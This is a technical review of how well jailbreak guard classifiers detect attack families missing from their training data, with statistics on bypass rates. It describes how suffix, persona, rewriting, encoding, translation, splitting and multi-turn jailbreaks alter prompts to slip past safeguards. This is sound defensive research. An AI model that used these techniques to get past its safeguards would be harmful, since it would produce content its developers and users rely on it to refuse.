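# How well jailbreak classifiers detect attack families missing from their training data

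## Guard classifiers and the main families of jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon or a fraudulent email. Training a chat model to refuse does not stop every jailbreak, so many operators add a second model, called a guard classifier. It labels a user's prompt or the chat model's response as allowed or blocked. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) called this kind of filtering the most widely used defence in production.

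Because the guard is separate, an operator can retrain it without changing the chat model. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of ten months of jailbreaks and ordinary requests from 2023, gives this as a reason for having a guard. Retraining a large chat model is slow and expensive, so its refusals often lag months behind the newest attacks.

A guard can check the prompt before it reaches the chat model, the response afterwards, or both. Checking the prompt can stop an attack before the chat model uses any computation on it. Checking the response has to wait until it is generated, but the harm may be obvious there even if the prompt disguised it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of these defences, found that the same detection model consistently adds more delay when placed after the chat model than before it. When a system uses both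 checks, the second matters only for what the first let through, so *GuardrailAgent* (2026) counts the prompts that its input check missed and then the share of those that its output check caught. A guard classifier needs only the text, whereas some other defences read the chat model's internal activations or gradients and therefore need access to its weights.

When the guard blocks an exchange, the user gets a stock refusal. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a jailbreak therefore succeeds only if the guard allows the exchange and the chat model gives a harmful answer.

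A guard classifier's label is based on a numerical score. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first output token, and Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, use that token's probability as the score. Prompt Guard 2, another Meta model, gives the probability that a prompt is malicious. In Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a harmless greeting scores 0.001 and a crude attempt to override the model's instructions scores 1.000. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. According to Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard 2*, the model's default verdict is the more probable of its two labels, which is equivalent to a threshold of one half.

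Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. The chosen threshold is the classifier's operating point, and it can greatly affect how classifiers compare. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* compares the first Prompt Guard with its successor on a private test set. Both ranked attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly, with areas under the curve of 0.987 and 0.998, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But when each model's threshold was set to block 1% of harmless prompts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%.

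### Harm classifiers and attack detectors

Llama Guard and Prompt Guard come from the same company and look for different things.

Llama Guard is a harm classifier, which recognises harmful content in any form. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to decide whether a text falls under any of six categories (violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, criminal planning). None of these categories concerns how a request is phrased. The model's input contains the category definitions as well as the conversation, so an operator can replace them. The input also specifies whether to judge the user's message or the chat model's reply. Later versions have more categories; Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* has 13 hazard categories.

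Prompt Guard detects attack techniques. It is far smaller, with 86 million parameters in the larger of its two current sizes, and it judges only prompts. It labels a prompt malicious if the prompt explicitly tries to override the model's existing instructions, in Meta's words "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". The label also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in third-party text that an application feeds to its model.

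Two invented prompts illustrate the difference. The first asks in plain words how to build a bomb. A harm classifier should block it, but an attack detector that follows Meta's definition should allow it, because the prompt does not try to override anything. The second prompt tells the model to drop its rules and play an unrestricted character, then asks for a lasagne recipe. The attack detector should block this one, even though the harm classifier should allow it. A low detection rate for Prompt Guard on plain harmful requests is therefore a fault only if someone deploys it as a harm classifier, and Meta presents it as a complement to content guards.

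The distinction between harm classifiers and jailbreak detectors is somewhat less clear in later guards. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *WildGuard* that open tools such as Llama Guard 2 did decently on plainly worded harmful requests and much worse on requests inside a jailbreak. They trained their own guard, WildGuard, on both kinds of prompt, with almost equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts among the jailbreak-style examples. WildGuard is still a harm classifier, because a jailbreak around a harmless question is labeled harmless. *GLiGuard* (2026) builds on the same training data, but its model predicts the harm category and the jailbreak strategy separately, and fixed rules combine the predictions into one verdict.

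### Wrapper and payload

The lasagne example is possible because a jailbreak has two parts. The payload is the harmful request. The wrapper is everything the jailbreak adds to the payload or does to it.

Piet and colleagues write a malicious prompt as *e* ∥ *p*, an exploit *e* joined to a payload *p*. Many jailbreaks that circulate online have this form, with a long text as the exploit and a blank for the user's request. Piet and colleagues call these universal jailbreaks and believe they make up most of the jailbreaks in real traffic so far. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) 	made a similar split in jailbreaks collected from the logs of real chatbot users, using GPT-4 to extract the core request from each of about 16,900 prompts and list the tactics around it. The average prompt used about six tactics.

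Not every jailbreak simply joins an exploit to a payload, though. When an attacker translates a request, the translation is the wrapper, and it replaces the payload's original words. The definition of a wrapper therefore has to include changes to the payload as well as additions to it.

### The families

Wang and colleagues sort jailbreaks mainly by how the attacker produced the prompt (by hand, by optimisation, with another model, by disguise, or over several turns). *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 methods into six groups by whether and how they alter the original question. For detection, grouping attacks by what they do to the text that reaches the classifier is more useful.

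Suffix attacks leave the payload in plain words and append a string found by automated search. The standard example is GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The string often looks like gibberish and stands out statistically. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, successful GCG prompts against the chat model Vicuna had a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model) of about 4,063, compared with roughly 9 to 14 for three methods that produce readable prose.

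Persona attacks ask the model to play a character, or enter a mode, that has no restrictions. The best known is DAN ("Do Anything Now"). The payload usually stays legible, but it is a small part of a long text. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Anything Now* that jailbreak prompts from online communities averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of ordinary prompts. Prompt Guard 2 takes at most 512 tokens at once, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning every segment.

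AutoDAN, a well-known method, does not fit well into either the suffix or the persona family. It is an automated search, and Wang and colleagues list it beside GCG. But it starts from a seed prompt, which is a jailbreak written by a person, and its output remains readable, so it looks much more like a handwritten jailbreak than a GCG suffix.

In rewriting attacks, a second language model writes the prompt. In PAIR, an attacker model proposes a prompt, a judge model scores the target's reply, and the attacker model revises the prompt. TAP is similar but adds an evaluator that discards unpromising candidates early. The classifier receives fluent prose written for one payload, often with the request itself rephrased.

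Encoding and translation attacks change the payload's form. The attacker encodes the request in a scheme such as Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, or translates it into a language in which the chat model has had little safety training. Chu and colleagues test Zulu, and Wang and colleagues test Bengali. A classifier can find the payload only if it can process the encoding or the language.

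Splitting attacks, such as DrAttack, break the request into fragments and may replace some of its words with synonyms. The fragments can look harmless individually, and the request becomes apparent only when a reader reassembles them.

Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation. Crescendo, for example, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the harmful one. A classifier that receives only the latest message doesn't receive the whole attack, but Llama Guard's input format can include the earlier turns.

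### What the public collections contain

Studies of guard classifiers repeatedly use the same few public collections. The collections' names don't reliably indicate what they contain, because some consist of payloads without any wrapper.

AdvBench, released with GCG, is one of these. Its "harmful behaviours" set contains 520 plain instructions, and *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) uses it as a test. An uncensored version of Vicuna generated the instructions from a few dozen examples the researchers wrote. The set is repetitive; Chu and colleagues counted 24 queries about bombs in it.

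HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues wrote them by hand, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. The behaviours are plain requests with no jailbreak added, including the 100 text behaviours that ask for copyrighted material and the 100 that come with a passage of context. Researchers create jailbreak prompts by running attack methods on these behaviours, and the HarmBench team has released such prompts as well. When a paper reports a guard's score "on HarmBench", readers therefore have to check whether the researchers used the plain requests or the jailbreak prompts.

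*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) keeps plain harmful requests separate from wrapped attacks. It has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. A separate collection holds the wrapped attacks, including GCG and PAIR prompts and handwritten ones from the website JailbreakChat. Of the 100 harmful requests, 18 come from AdvBench and another 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, so these collections overlap. Wang and colleagues applied six attack methods to the 100 harmful requests, which is a common way to turn a list of requests into a test of jailbreak detection.

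JailbreakHub, by contrast, is a collection of wrappers. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, largely from users' tags. The forbidden questions to go with them are in a separate set. Shen and colleagues had three people label a sample of 400 prompts and report almost perfect agreement, but Piet and colleagues call the labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand. Both findings can be true, because labellers can agree with one another and still disagree with the users' tags. Piet and colleagues also object that JailbreakHub's ordinary prompts don't represent what people normally type into a chatbot, because they come from prompt-engineering forums.

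WildJailbreak, the dataset that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, contains 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 wrapped harmful ones and 78,706 wrapped harmless ones. Language models wrote the wrapped harmful prompts by applying two to seven tactics from the chat logs to each plain request. Human users devised these tactics, so this method does not produce machine-searched suffixes like those from GCG.

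Such data covers some attack families and not others, and a guard trained on it does get different results by family. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares two attacks on the same guard. A genetic search succeeded in 3% of attempts and an attack driven by a language model in about 19%, although the search tried a median of 720 candidates per request and the language model only 24. The order reversed against a different safeguard, a prompt that primes the chat model to refuse, where the search succeeded in 75% of attempts and the language model in 7%. We cannot tell from these figures whether the guard did worse on the second attack because it was unfamiliar or harder to detect. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests unfamiliarity more directly by holding out each of ten sources of harmful prompts in turn, including GCG, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks.

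## What it means for an attack family to be missing from training

Researchers call an attack "unseen" in at least five different situations. A classifier can do well in one and badly in another, so a claim about unseen attacks means little unless the reader knows which situation the test covered.

### Five grades of "unseen"

The weakest grade is a new variant of a known technique. A developer might train a classifier on some GCG suffixes and test it on others. A good score shows that the classifier did more than memorise particular strings, though even this is doubtful when a method produces very similar variants. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, successful AutoDAN prompts against Vicuna had an average pairwise sentence-embedding similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for PAIR, even though the AutoDAN prompts carried different harmful requests. Splitting a set of AutoDAN prompts at random will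 therefore put near copies in both the training and test data.

The second grade is a new dataset of a known technique. The test prompts come from a different source than the training data, but the training data includes the same kind of attack. A good score here suggests that the classifier does not depend on the formatting or topics of one collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests this with a leave-one-dataset-out protocol, which trains a classifier on every dataset but one and tests it on the one left out. Scores fall well below those from ordinary cross-validation. Fomin says the protocol measures true out-of-distribution generalisation. That is right for datasets but not necessarily for techniques, since the omitted dataset's technique may also appear in a dataset used for training. Two of the 18 datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, were similar enough that Fomin merged them, because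 they use identical system prompts about protecting a password.

In the third grade, the researcher deliberately holds out a technique by removing it from every training dataset. Fomin also runs this kind of test and calls it leave-one-category-out. How broadly the category is defined matters a good deal. COLD, another method that Chu and colleagues tested, appends optimised text of fixed length, as GCG does, so a researcher who holds out GCG but keeps COLD still has suffix attacks in the training data. The source of the remaining examples matters too. Fomin points out that TaskTracker, an earlier detector that works from a model's activations, was tested on held-out attack types, but its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, so its results don't show how well it detects new attack types in prompts from other datasets.

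The fourth grade covers attacks that appeared after training. An outsider can establish this without access to the training data, because if the developer fixed a guard's weights before anyone published the attack, the attack's prompts cannot have been in the training set. This doesn't work for guards whose weights change, and Rao and colleagues describe commercial moderation services as "non-static". An attack published after training may also use old techniques. WildTeaming, the pipeline behind WildJailbreak, appeared in June 2024, six months after Llama Guard, but it recombines tactics that chatbot users had already devised. In real traffic, such as the ten months that Piet and colleagues studied, a month's new jailbreaks can include both new techniques and rewordings of old ones, and a single score averages over them.

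The fifth grade depends on the classifier rather than the attack. The developer trained the classifier on harmful and harmless content but no jailbreaks, so every wrapper is unseen. Testing it on jailbreaks shows whether it still recognises a payload inside a wrapper. The test can't show whether the classifier generalises from one jailbreak to another, because it was trained on none. Only harm classifiers can fall into this grade, since an attack detector needs attacks as positive training examples.

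### What developers have disclosed

The first Llama Guard is the clearest candidate for the fifth grade. Inan and colleagues took the first human message from conversations that Anthropic collected in 2022 for harmlessness research. They used an internal Llama model to generate a mix of cooperative and refusing replies, and Meta's red team labelled both the prompts and the replies. Three quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses went into training. They do not mention using any collection of jailbreaks.

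"No jailbreaks" is a slight exaggeration. In WildTeaming, GPT-4 looked for jailbreak tactics in 500 queries from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of such prompts, and found 1.8 per query, compared with 6.6 in a set of DAN prompts. Some of the people who wrote the Anthropic prompts evidently disguised their requests a little. Llama Guard's labelled prompts are also spread unevenly across topics. Only 166 concern guns and illegal weapons and 89 concern suicide and self-harm, compared with 3,915 for criminal planning. If Llama Guard misses a disguised request about weapons, the disguise may not be the only cause, because the guard had few plain requests about weapons to learn from.

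Less is public about the later versions of Llama Guard. Rao and colleagues list the training data of Llama Guard 2 as unreleased, as they do for the first version. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes the third version's training data as the original English data, which it traces to HH-RLHF, plus "human and synthetically generated data" for new harm categories, other languages and tool use. It describes some of these additions, such as harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse and model-written requests to abuse a code interpreter, but identifies no jailbreak dataset. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Llama Guard 4 builds on the data for Llama Guard 3 and adds multilingual examples and examples with several images.

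The added languages make it harder to say whether translation attacks are missing from training. Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, but not Bengali or Zulu, which Wang and colleagues and Chu and colleagues used for their attacks. A benchmark would count a harmful request in either Hindi or Zulu as a translation attack, even though Hindi is ordinary input for this guard and Zulu is outside what Meta says it supports.

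Prompt Guard was trained on jailbreaks, but nobody outside Meta can tell which ones. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card of the first version, lists harmless web text, ordinary user prompts, open-source datasets of injections and jailbreaks, synthetic injections, and data from red-teaming earlier versions of the model, but it doesn't name the datasets. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* gives the same description for the second version, and Meta's *Prompt Guard* page adds that these models were trained on "a large corpus of known vulnerabilities". Both versions came out after the GCG paper, so that corpus could easily include GCG prompts, and outside researchers can't tell whether GCG is unseen for Prompt Guard.

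WildGuard's training data is relatively open. Rao and colleagues released all 86,759 items and explained where they came from. Most are synthetic. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, and WildTeaming turned many of them into jailbreak-style prompts. The rest include 1,888 prompts from real chat logs and 9,491 from older hand-written safety datasets, including Anthropic's. None of the methods used to build the dataset generates suffixes by automated search.

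GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a label, was trained partly on WildGuard's data. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, list two other moderation datasets, AEGIS and ToxicChat, among its other sources, and therefore treat its results on all three datasets as in-domain. IBM trained another guard, Granite Guardian, on human-annotated and synthetic data chosen partly to make it resist adversarial attacks, so it should not be treated as untrained on jailbreaks either.

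For the two families that matter most in this comparison, the disclosures amount to the following.

| Guard | Suffix attacks in training | Persona attacks in training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | None described | None collected as such |
| Llama Guard 2 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | None named, but some data is undescribed | None named, but some data is undescribed |
| Prompt Guard 1 and 2 | Possible; datasets unnamed | Likely; datasets unnamed |
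| WildGuard | None in the published recipe | Yes, through tactics taken from users |
| GuardReasoner | Unclear from the named sources | Yes, through WildGuard's data |

### Attacks with a shared seed prompt

Even when the training data is fully disclosed, an attack's name doesn't reliably show whether its text is new to the classifier. Attacks with different names can share a seed prompt, meaning that prompts from each derive from the same existing jailbreak. Chu and colleagues identify four automated methods that start from human-written jailbreaks: AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, LAA and MasterKey. GCG, COLD, PAIR and TAP don't need a human-written jailbreak.

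Attacks with different names can be closely related. MasterKey, for example, fine-tunes a language model to rewrite existing jailbreaks. Its code was unavailable, so Chu and colleagues applied the best template in the MasterKey paper to AIM, a persona prompt from JailbreakChat. Their results list AIM and MasterKey in separate rows, but their MasterKey prompts are rewrites of AIM. Wang and colleagues also describe AIM as a foundation for generating further attack prompts. A guard trained on AIM and tested on these MasterKey prompts would therefore face a new variant of an attack it was trained on.

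Seeded prompts can inherit a lot of text. In Chu and colleagues' study, the forbidden questions averaged about 15 tokens, while AIM prompts averaged 383 and all four seeded methods averaged more than 300. Such prompts are therefore mostly wrapper, and much of the wrapper may come from the seed. Chu and colleagues report that defences stop seeded attacks easily and attribute this to the attacks' similar patterns.

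LAA is also hard to assign to one family because it combines a prompt template with a suffix found by random search. If a researcher holds out suffix attacks but leaves persona templates in training, the template in every LAA prompt may resemble the training data. A better procedure is to remove the payloads, compare the remaining text, and keep all prompts derived from the same seed on the same side of the split. This is difficult for collections of prompts copied between forums because it requires records of where each prompt came from.

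### ARBITER and its "out-of-domain" test

The same problem can arise between whole datasets. Islam and colleagues introduced ARBITER, a guard that writes a short case for a harmless reading of the prompt and another for a harmful reading, then weighs them and gives a label. They trained one version on WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, and tested it on WildJailbreak, where it missed 3.85% of the harmful jailbreaks and blocked 7.62% of the harmless prompts. They call this an out-of-domain evaluation and take the results as evidence that ARBITER detects jailbreaks reliably.

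Both datasets get their jailbreak-style prompts from WildTeaming, with tactics from the same two sets of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests for both datasets, covering 13 risk categories inspired by the same earlier taxonomy. Many of the harmless plain requests follow the categories of XSTest, a set of innocent questions that look dangerous.

The WildJailbreak paper calls its test sets "held-out in-domain". That label refers to models trained on WildJailbreak, so it doesn't strictly contradict Islam and colleagues, who treat a different dataset as a different domain. But WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak use the same attack generator. Even if they have no prompts in common, the result shows that ARBITER can handle new output from a familiar pipeline, which is much closer to the first grade than to the third.

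ARBITER's other results support this reading. On the WildGuardMix test set, which Islam and colleagues count as in-domain, the same version missed 13.66% of harmful prompts, more than three times its miss rate on WildJailbreak. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the WildGuardMix test set also includes plain requests and uses human labels. Still, the supposed change of domain to WildJailbreak did not make the task harder.

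In a more demanding comparison, Islam and colleagues also trained versions on other data and ran them on the WildGuardMix test. The version trained on AEGIS2.0 missed 15.52%, slightly more than the version trained on WildGuardMix, but it blocked about twice as many harmless prompts (12.26% against 6.18%). The version trained on ToxicChat missed 36.34%. All three training sets contain jailbreaks, so these figures are evidence about new datasets, not about a missing technique. They also show how much an "out-of-domain" result can depend on which other dataset the developer trained on.

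### Exposure through the base model

A guard learns from its pretraining data as well as its fine-tuning data. Llama Guard 3 is fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and by then persona prompts had circulated on public websites for more than a year. Meta warns that pretraining data may limit the guard's performance, but that data could also help if it included jailbreaks or articles about them.

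ARBITER has another source of exposure because it starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. WildTeaming notes that the safety-training data of frontier models is closed even when the weights are open, so nobody outside Meta can establish that any given well-known jailbreak is entirely new to ARBITER. The first Prompt Guard is simpler in this respect because it builds on mDeBERTa, a small Microsoft model that predates ChatGPT. Any exposure to ChatGPT jailbreaks must therefore have come from Meta's own training.

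Exposure to jailbreaks in pretraining does not seem to be enough for a guard to detect them, and pretraining text carries no label telling the model to block it. Llama Guard 2 builds on Llama 3, which also postdates the famous persona prompts, so its pretraining data could have included them. Yet on Rao and colleagues' test set, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms) was 85.6 on plain prompts and 46.1 on jailbreak-style ones. Pretraining may still make it easier for a guard to learn from a few labelled jailbreaks, but testing the finished guard can't show how much of its performance comes from pretraining and how much from the labelled examples. Comparing two guards with the same base model at least keeps the pretraining exposure equal.

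### Synthetic data that resembles published attacks

Synthetic training data can also cover a technique without containing any prompts from the method that made it famous. WildGuard's published data recipe includes no PAIR prompts, but PAIR, like WildTeaming, has a language model rewrite the harmful request. The two methods also overlap in tactics. In their attack experiments, the WildTeaming researchers always included the tactic of supplying the opening of the desired answer, because PAIR's instructions to its attacker model mention it.

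Calling PAIR a missing family for WildGuard would be misleading, because the training data contains close relatives of PAIR even though it doesn't include PAIR by name. GCG is missing, because WildTeaming produces nothing like its suffixes. Since a guard's training data can resemble one attack and not another, each grade applies to a pair of guard and attack, not to a guard alone.

Prompt Guard's synthetic injections and red-teaming data make it harder to tell whether an attack family was missing from training. Red-teamers testing an earlier version could have tried any published method, and the successful prompts would then have entered the next version's training set.

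### Which grade a claim of generalisation needs

A claim that a guard generalises to new attack families needs at least the third grade, with both the technique and its seeded descendants removed from all datasets. Success on new variants or new datasets is worth reporting, but a guard that achieves it can still fail completely on a family it has never encountered. Results from a guard trained without jailbreaks support a narrower claim, that learning to recognise plain harmful requests helps it recognise the same kind of requests wrapped in a jailbreak.

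To tell whether a classifier misses attacks from a held-out family because they are unfamiliar or because they are hard to detect, researchers need to compare it with a second classifier, identical except that its training data includes the family. Rao and colleagues came close to this design when they retrained WildGuard without its synthetic jailbreak-style prompts. Removing them lowered the F1 score on jailbreak-style test prompts from 85.5 to 77.1. The comparison has two weaknesses. By the published counts, the removed prompts made up about 47% of all training items, so the retrained classifier also had far less data. Its training data also probably still contained some jailbreaks, because it kept prompts from the same real chat logs that supplied WildTeaming's tactics.

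Even so, the comparison is better evidence about the effect of missing training data than a ranking of different guards would be. Retrained without any WildTeaming prompts, WildGuard still scored 31 points above Llama Guard 2 on the same test. The absence of those prompts cannot explain that gap, and the two guards differ in base model, harm policy and the rest of their training data.

Outsiders can't run such an experiment on a guard whose training data is secret. For Prompt Guard, the best available substitute is to test a version on an attack that was published after that version's release and whose technique and wording are not based on older jailbreaks.

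## How bypass rates are measured

The bypass rate is the share of attack prompts that a guard classifier lets through. Chu and colleagues use this name, while Wang and colleagues call it the pass guardrail rate. For a guard that checks prompts, researchers can calculate the rate from the guard's verdicts alone, without having a chat model answer the prompts or judging whether its answers are harmful.

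The attack success rate describes the guard and the chat model together. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a system with an input guard as successful only if

Assess(*P*) = allow and Judge(*R*, *G*) = true,

where *P* is the attack prompt, *R* is the chat model's response and *G* is the harmful goal. The bypass rate covers only the first condition, so on the same prompts the attack success rate can't be higher than the bypass rate.

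The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guard blocks. Wang and colleagues measure it on 805 everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval collection and 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look toxic.

Papers don't use "bypass rate" and "attack success rate" consistently. *SusFactor*, by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, reports an "attack success rate" for guards tested with no chat model behind them, which is a bypass rate. The difference matters because the attack success rate can be low even when the guard catches nothing. Prompt Guard let through all 315 of Wang and colleagues' Bengali prompts, but the attack success rate was only 4.4%, exactly the same as when the chat model, Llama-3-8B, had no guard.

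The attack success rate also depends on the judge and on the payloads. Wang and colleagues found that GCG succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 13% of cases, whereas Chu and colleagues found 51% for the same attack and chat model, with the same number of optimisation steps. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether the response added anything to the question, gave the attacker what they wanted, and contained any of the requested content. Their questions also cover topics such as political activities, which chat models often discuss freely. Llama-3-8B answered 39% of the questions with no jailbreak, so GCG doesn't account for all of the 51%.

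Judges make mistakes too. Chu and colleagues compared their judge with the majority vote of three human labellers on 640 responses, and it agreed with the vote on 94.84%. Simple string matching agreed on 75.63%, and a judge model that gave a single label agreed on 67.03%. Fomin found that results also vary with the wording of a judge's prompt. Some studies use a guard classifier as the judge, as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) does with Llama Guard 3. If a study used the same model and instructions for both filtering and judging, the judge would rarely label a response harmful after the filter had passed it, so the attack success rate would be close to zero whatever the chat model had written.

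Bypass rates for guards that check responses should be treated separately from those for guards that check prompts. When Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner check responses in Wang and colleagues' tests, each one's pass rate equals its attack success rate, which implies that a harmless refusal doesn't count as a pass for these three. Averaged over nine attacks on Llama-3-8B, Llama Guard's pass rate falls from 70.4% when it checks prompts to 22.5% when it checks responses. The attack success rate barely changes, from 22.7% to 22.5%, so most of the drop in pass rate comes from the chat model's own refusals.

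### GCG against Llama Guard and Llama-3-8B

Wang and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3-8B on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without a filter, 13 of the 100 attack prompts succeeded. Llama Guard, used as an input filter, failed to flag 39 of the prompts. When the filter screened prompts before they reached the model, 10 attacks succeeded.

If the guard and the chat model failed independently, the combined rate would be 0.39 × 0.13, or about 5%. The actual rate is 10%, about twice that. Assuming the 10 successes are among the original 13, the guard passed 39% of all the prompts but 77% of the ones that worked on the chat model. It blocked 61 of the 100 attacks but reduced the number of successes only from 13 to 10, because most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

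The same prompts therefore seem to get past both defences. Some of the 100 requests may be mild enough for both the guard and the chat model to treat as acceptable, or some prompts may obscure the request from both. The totals can't separate these explanations.

In the test of 100 prompts, the guard passed 10 of the 13 that succeeded, which is unlikely to be chance. If the guard's verdicts were unrelated to the chat model's, it would pass 10 or more of the 13 about 4 times in 1,000. But the result depends on very few prompts, and with 8 passes instead of 10, that probability would be about 7 in 100. The calculation also assumes that the chat model answered each prompt the same way in both runs.

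A larger set from the same study shows the same pattern. Of 1,000 human-written jailbreaks from JailbreakHub, 78 worked on Llama-3-8B alone and Llama Guard let 563 through. If these two outcomes were independent, 44 jailbreaks would be expected to succeed with both in place, but Wang and colleagues found 62. The results were close to independent for GCG prompts made for Vicuna, a much weaker chat model. Of those prompts, 89% worked on Vicuna alone, 39% got past the guard, and 37% succeeded with both in place, against a predicted 35%. This is weak evidence against the pattern, since almost every prompt works on Vicuna and the combined rate could not have exceeded 39%.

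Multiplying a guard's bypass rate by a chat model's failure rate can make the combined system look about twice as good as it is.

### Sampling error

Prompt Guard passed 8 of the same 100 GCG prompts. Its bypass rate on that sample is 8%, but another 100 prompts from the same source could easily give 5 or 12. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a common choice for proportions, is

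( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 passes in 100 it runs from about 4% to 15%. For Llama Guard's 39 in 100 it runs from 30% to 49%. The two guards clearly differ on GCG, but a guard with a measured rate of 8% and another with 12% might well be equally good.

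*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because the normal approximation is inaccurate near 0% and 100%, where many guard results fall. When none of 100 prompts gets past the guard, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the guard is certain never to miss. The Wilson interval extends from 0% to 3.7%. Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly: 80 passes in 1,000 gives an interval of about 6.5% to 9.8%.

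These intervals are accurate only if the prompts are independent, and attack prompts often aren't. A guard that misses one of a hundred nearly identical AutoDAN prompts will probably miss most of them, so testing on them provides much less information than testing on a hundred unrelated prompts. The calculated intervals are then too narrow.

### Comparing guards on the same prompts

When researchers test two guards on the same prompts, comparing separate confidence intervals for their bypass rates ignores how the guards did on each prompt. Both guards catch some prompts and both miss others, so only the prompts on which they disagree show which guard is better.

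McNemar's test compares guards A and B using only the number of prompts that A caught and B missed and the number that B caught and A missed. If the guards are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favor A as B, like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

Suppose guard A lets through 8 of 100 attacks and guard B lets through 16 of the same 100. A test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.08. If B let through all 8 of the attacks that A did, the guards disagree on 8 prompts, all in A's favour, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008. If they missed entirely different prompts, they disagree on 24, split 16 to 8 in A's favour, and the p-value is 0.15. The bypass rates are the same in both cases, so McNemar's test can't be run from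 a table of rates alone. Researchers have to publish, or at least keep, the verdict on each prompt.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) does run the test. On one dataset, its own classifier was right and WildGuard wrong on 1,962 prompts, while the reverse was true on only 130, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error. On another dataset, the same classifier did not differ significantly from Prompt Guard (p = 0.076), the only such result among 30 comparisons. These counts include verdicts on harmless prompts as well as attacks, so a classifier could come out ahead by blocking fewer harmless prompts. A comparison of bypass rates should use only the attack prompts.

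Not every study pairs its comparisons. *Breaking the Assumptions* uses a chi-squared test and states that it treats the prompts as independent. Exact pairing is impossible for some attacks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer (an automated method that mutates human-written jailbreaks) and the multi-turn attack X-Teaming generate new prompts on every run, so no two guards receive the same ones.

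These reruns can change the measured bypass rate a lot. TAP succeeded against Vicuna in 53% of cases with no guard and in 83% with a perplexity filter. The filter passed every prompt, so the 30-point difference probably comes from running the search again. Differences of a few points between guards on TAP are therefore very weak evidence that one guard is better.

### Operating points and false alarms

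A bypass rate is informative only alongside a false positive rate, because a guard that blocked everything would have a bypass rate of zero. The best-known guards make very different trade-offs between the two rates.

Silverstein and colleagues work at 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for new jailbreaks and makes its own guard classifier, SusFactor. They compared SusFactor with competing guards at default settings on two test sets. The first consists of 338 successful attacks from JailbreakBench and its 100 harmless requests, each of which shares a topic with a harmful one. The second, WildGuardTest, is the test portion of WildGuardMix and includes both plain requests and jailbreaks. The last two guards in the table are commercial moderation services.

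| Guard | JailbreakBench: attacks missed | JailbreakBench: harmless prompts flagged | WildGuardTest: harmful prompts missed | WildGuardTest: harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 45.0% | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.1% | 23.0% | 34.9% | 3.8% |
| SusFactor | 12.1% | 9.0% | 25.6% | 12.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 23.7% | 4.0% | 72.4% | 9.8% |
| Mistral Moderation | 7.7% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
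| OpenAI Moderation | 32.8% | 17.5% | 55.8% | 8.5% |

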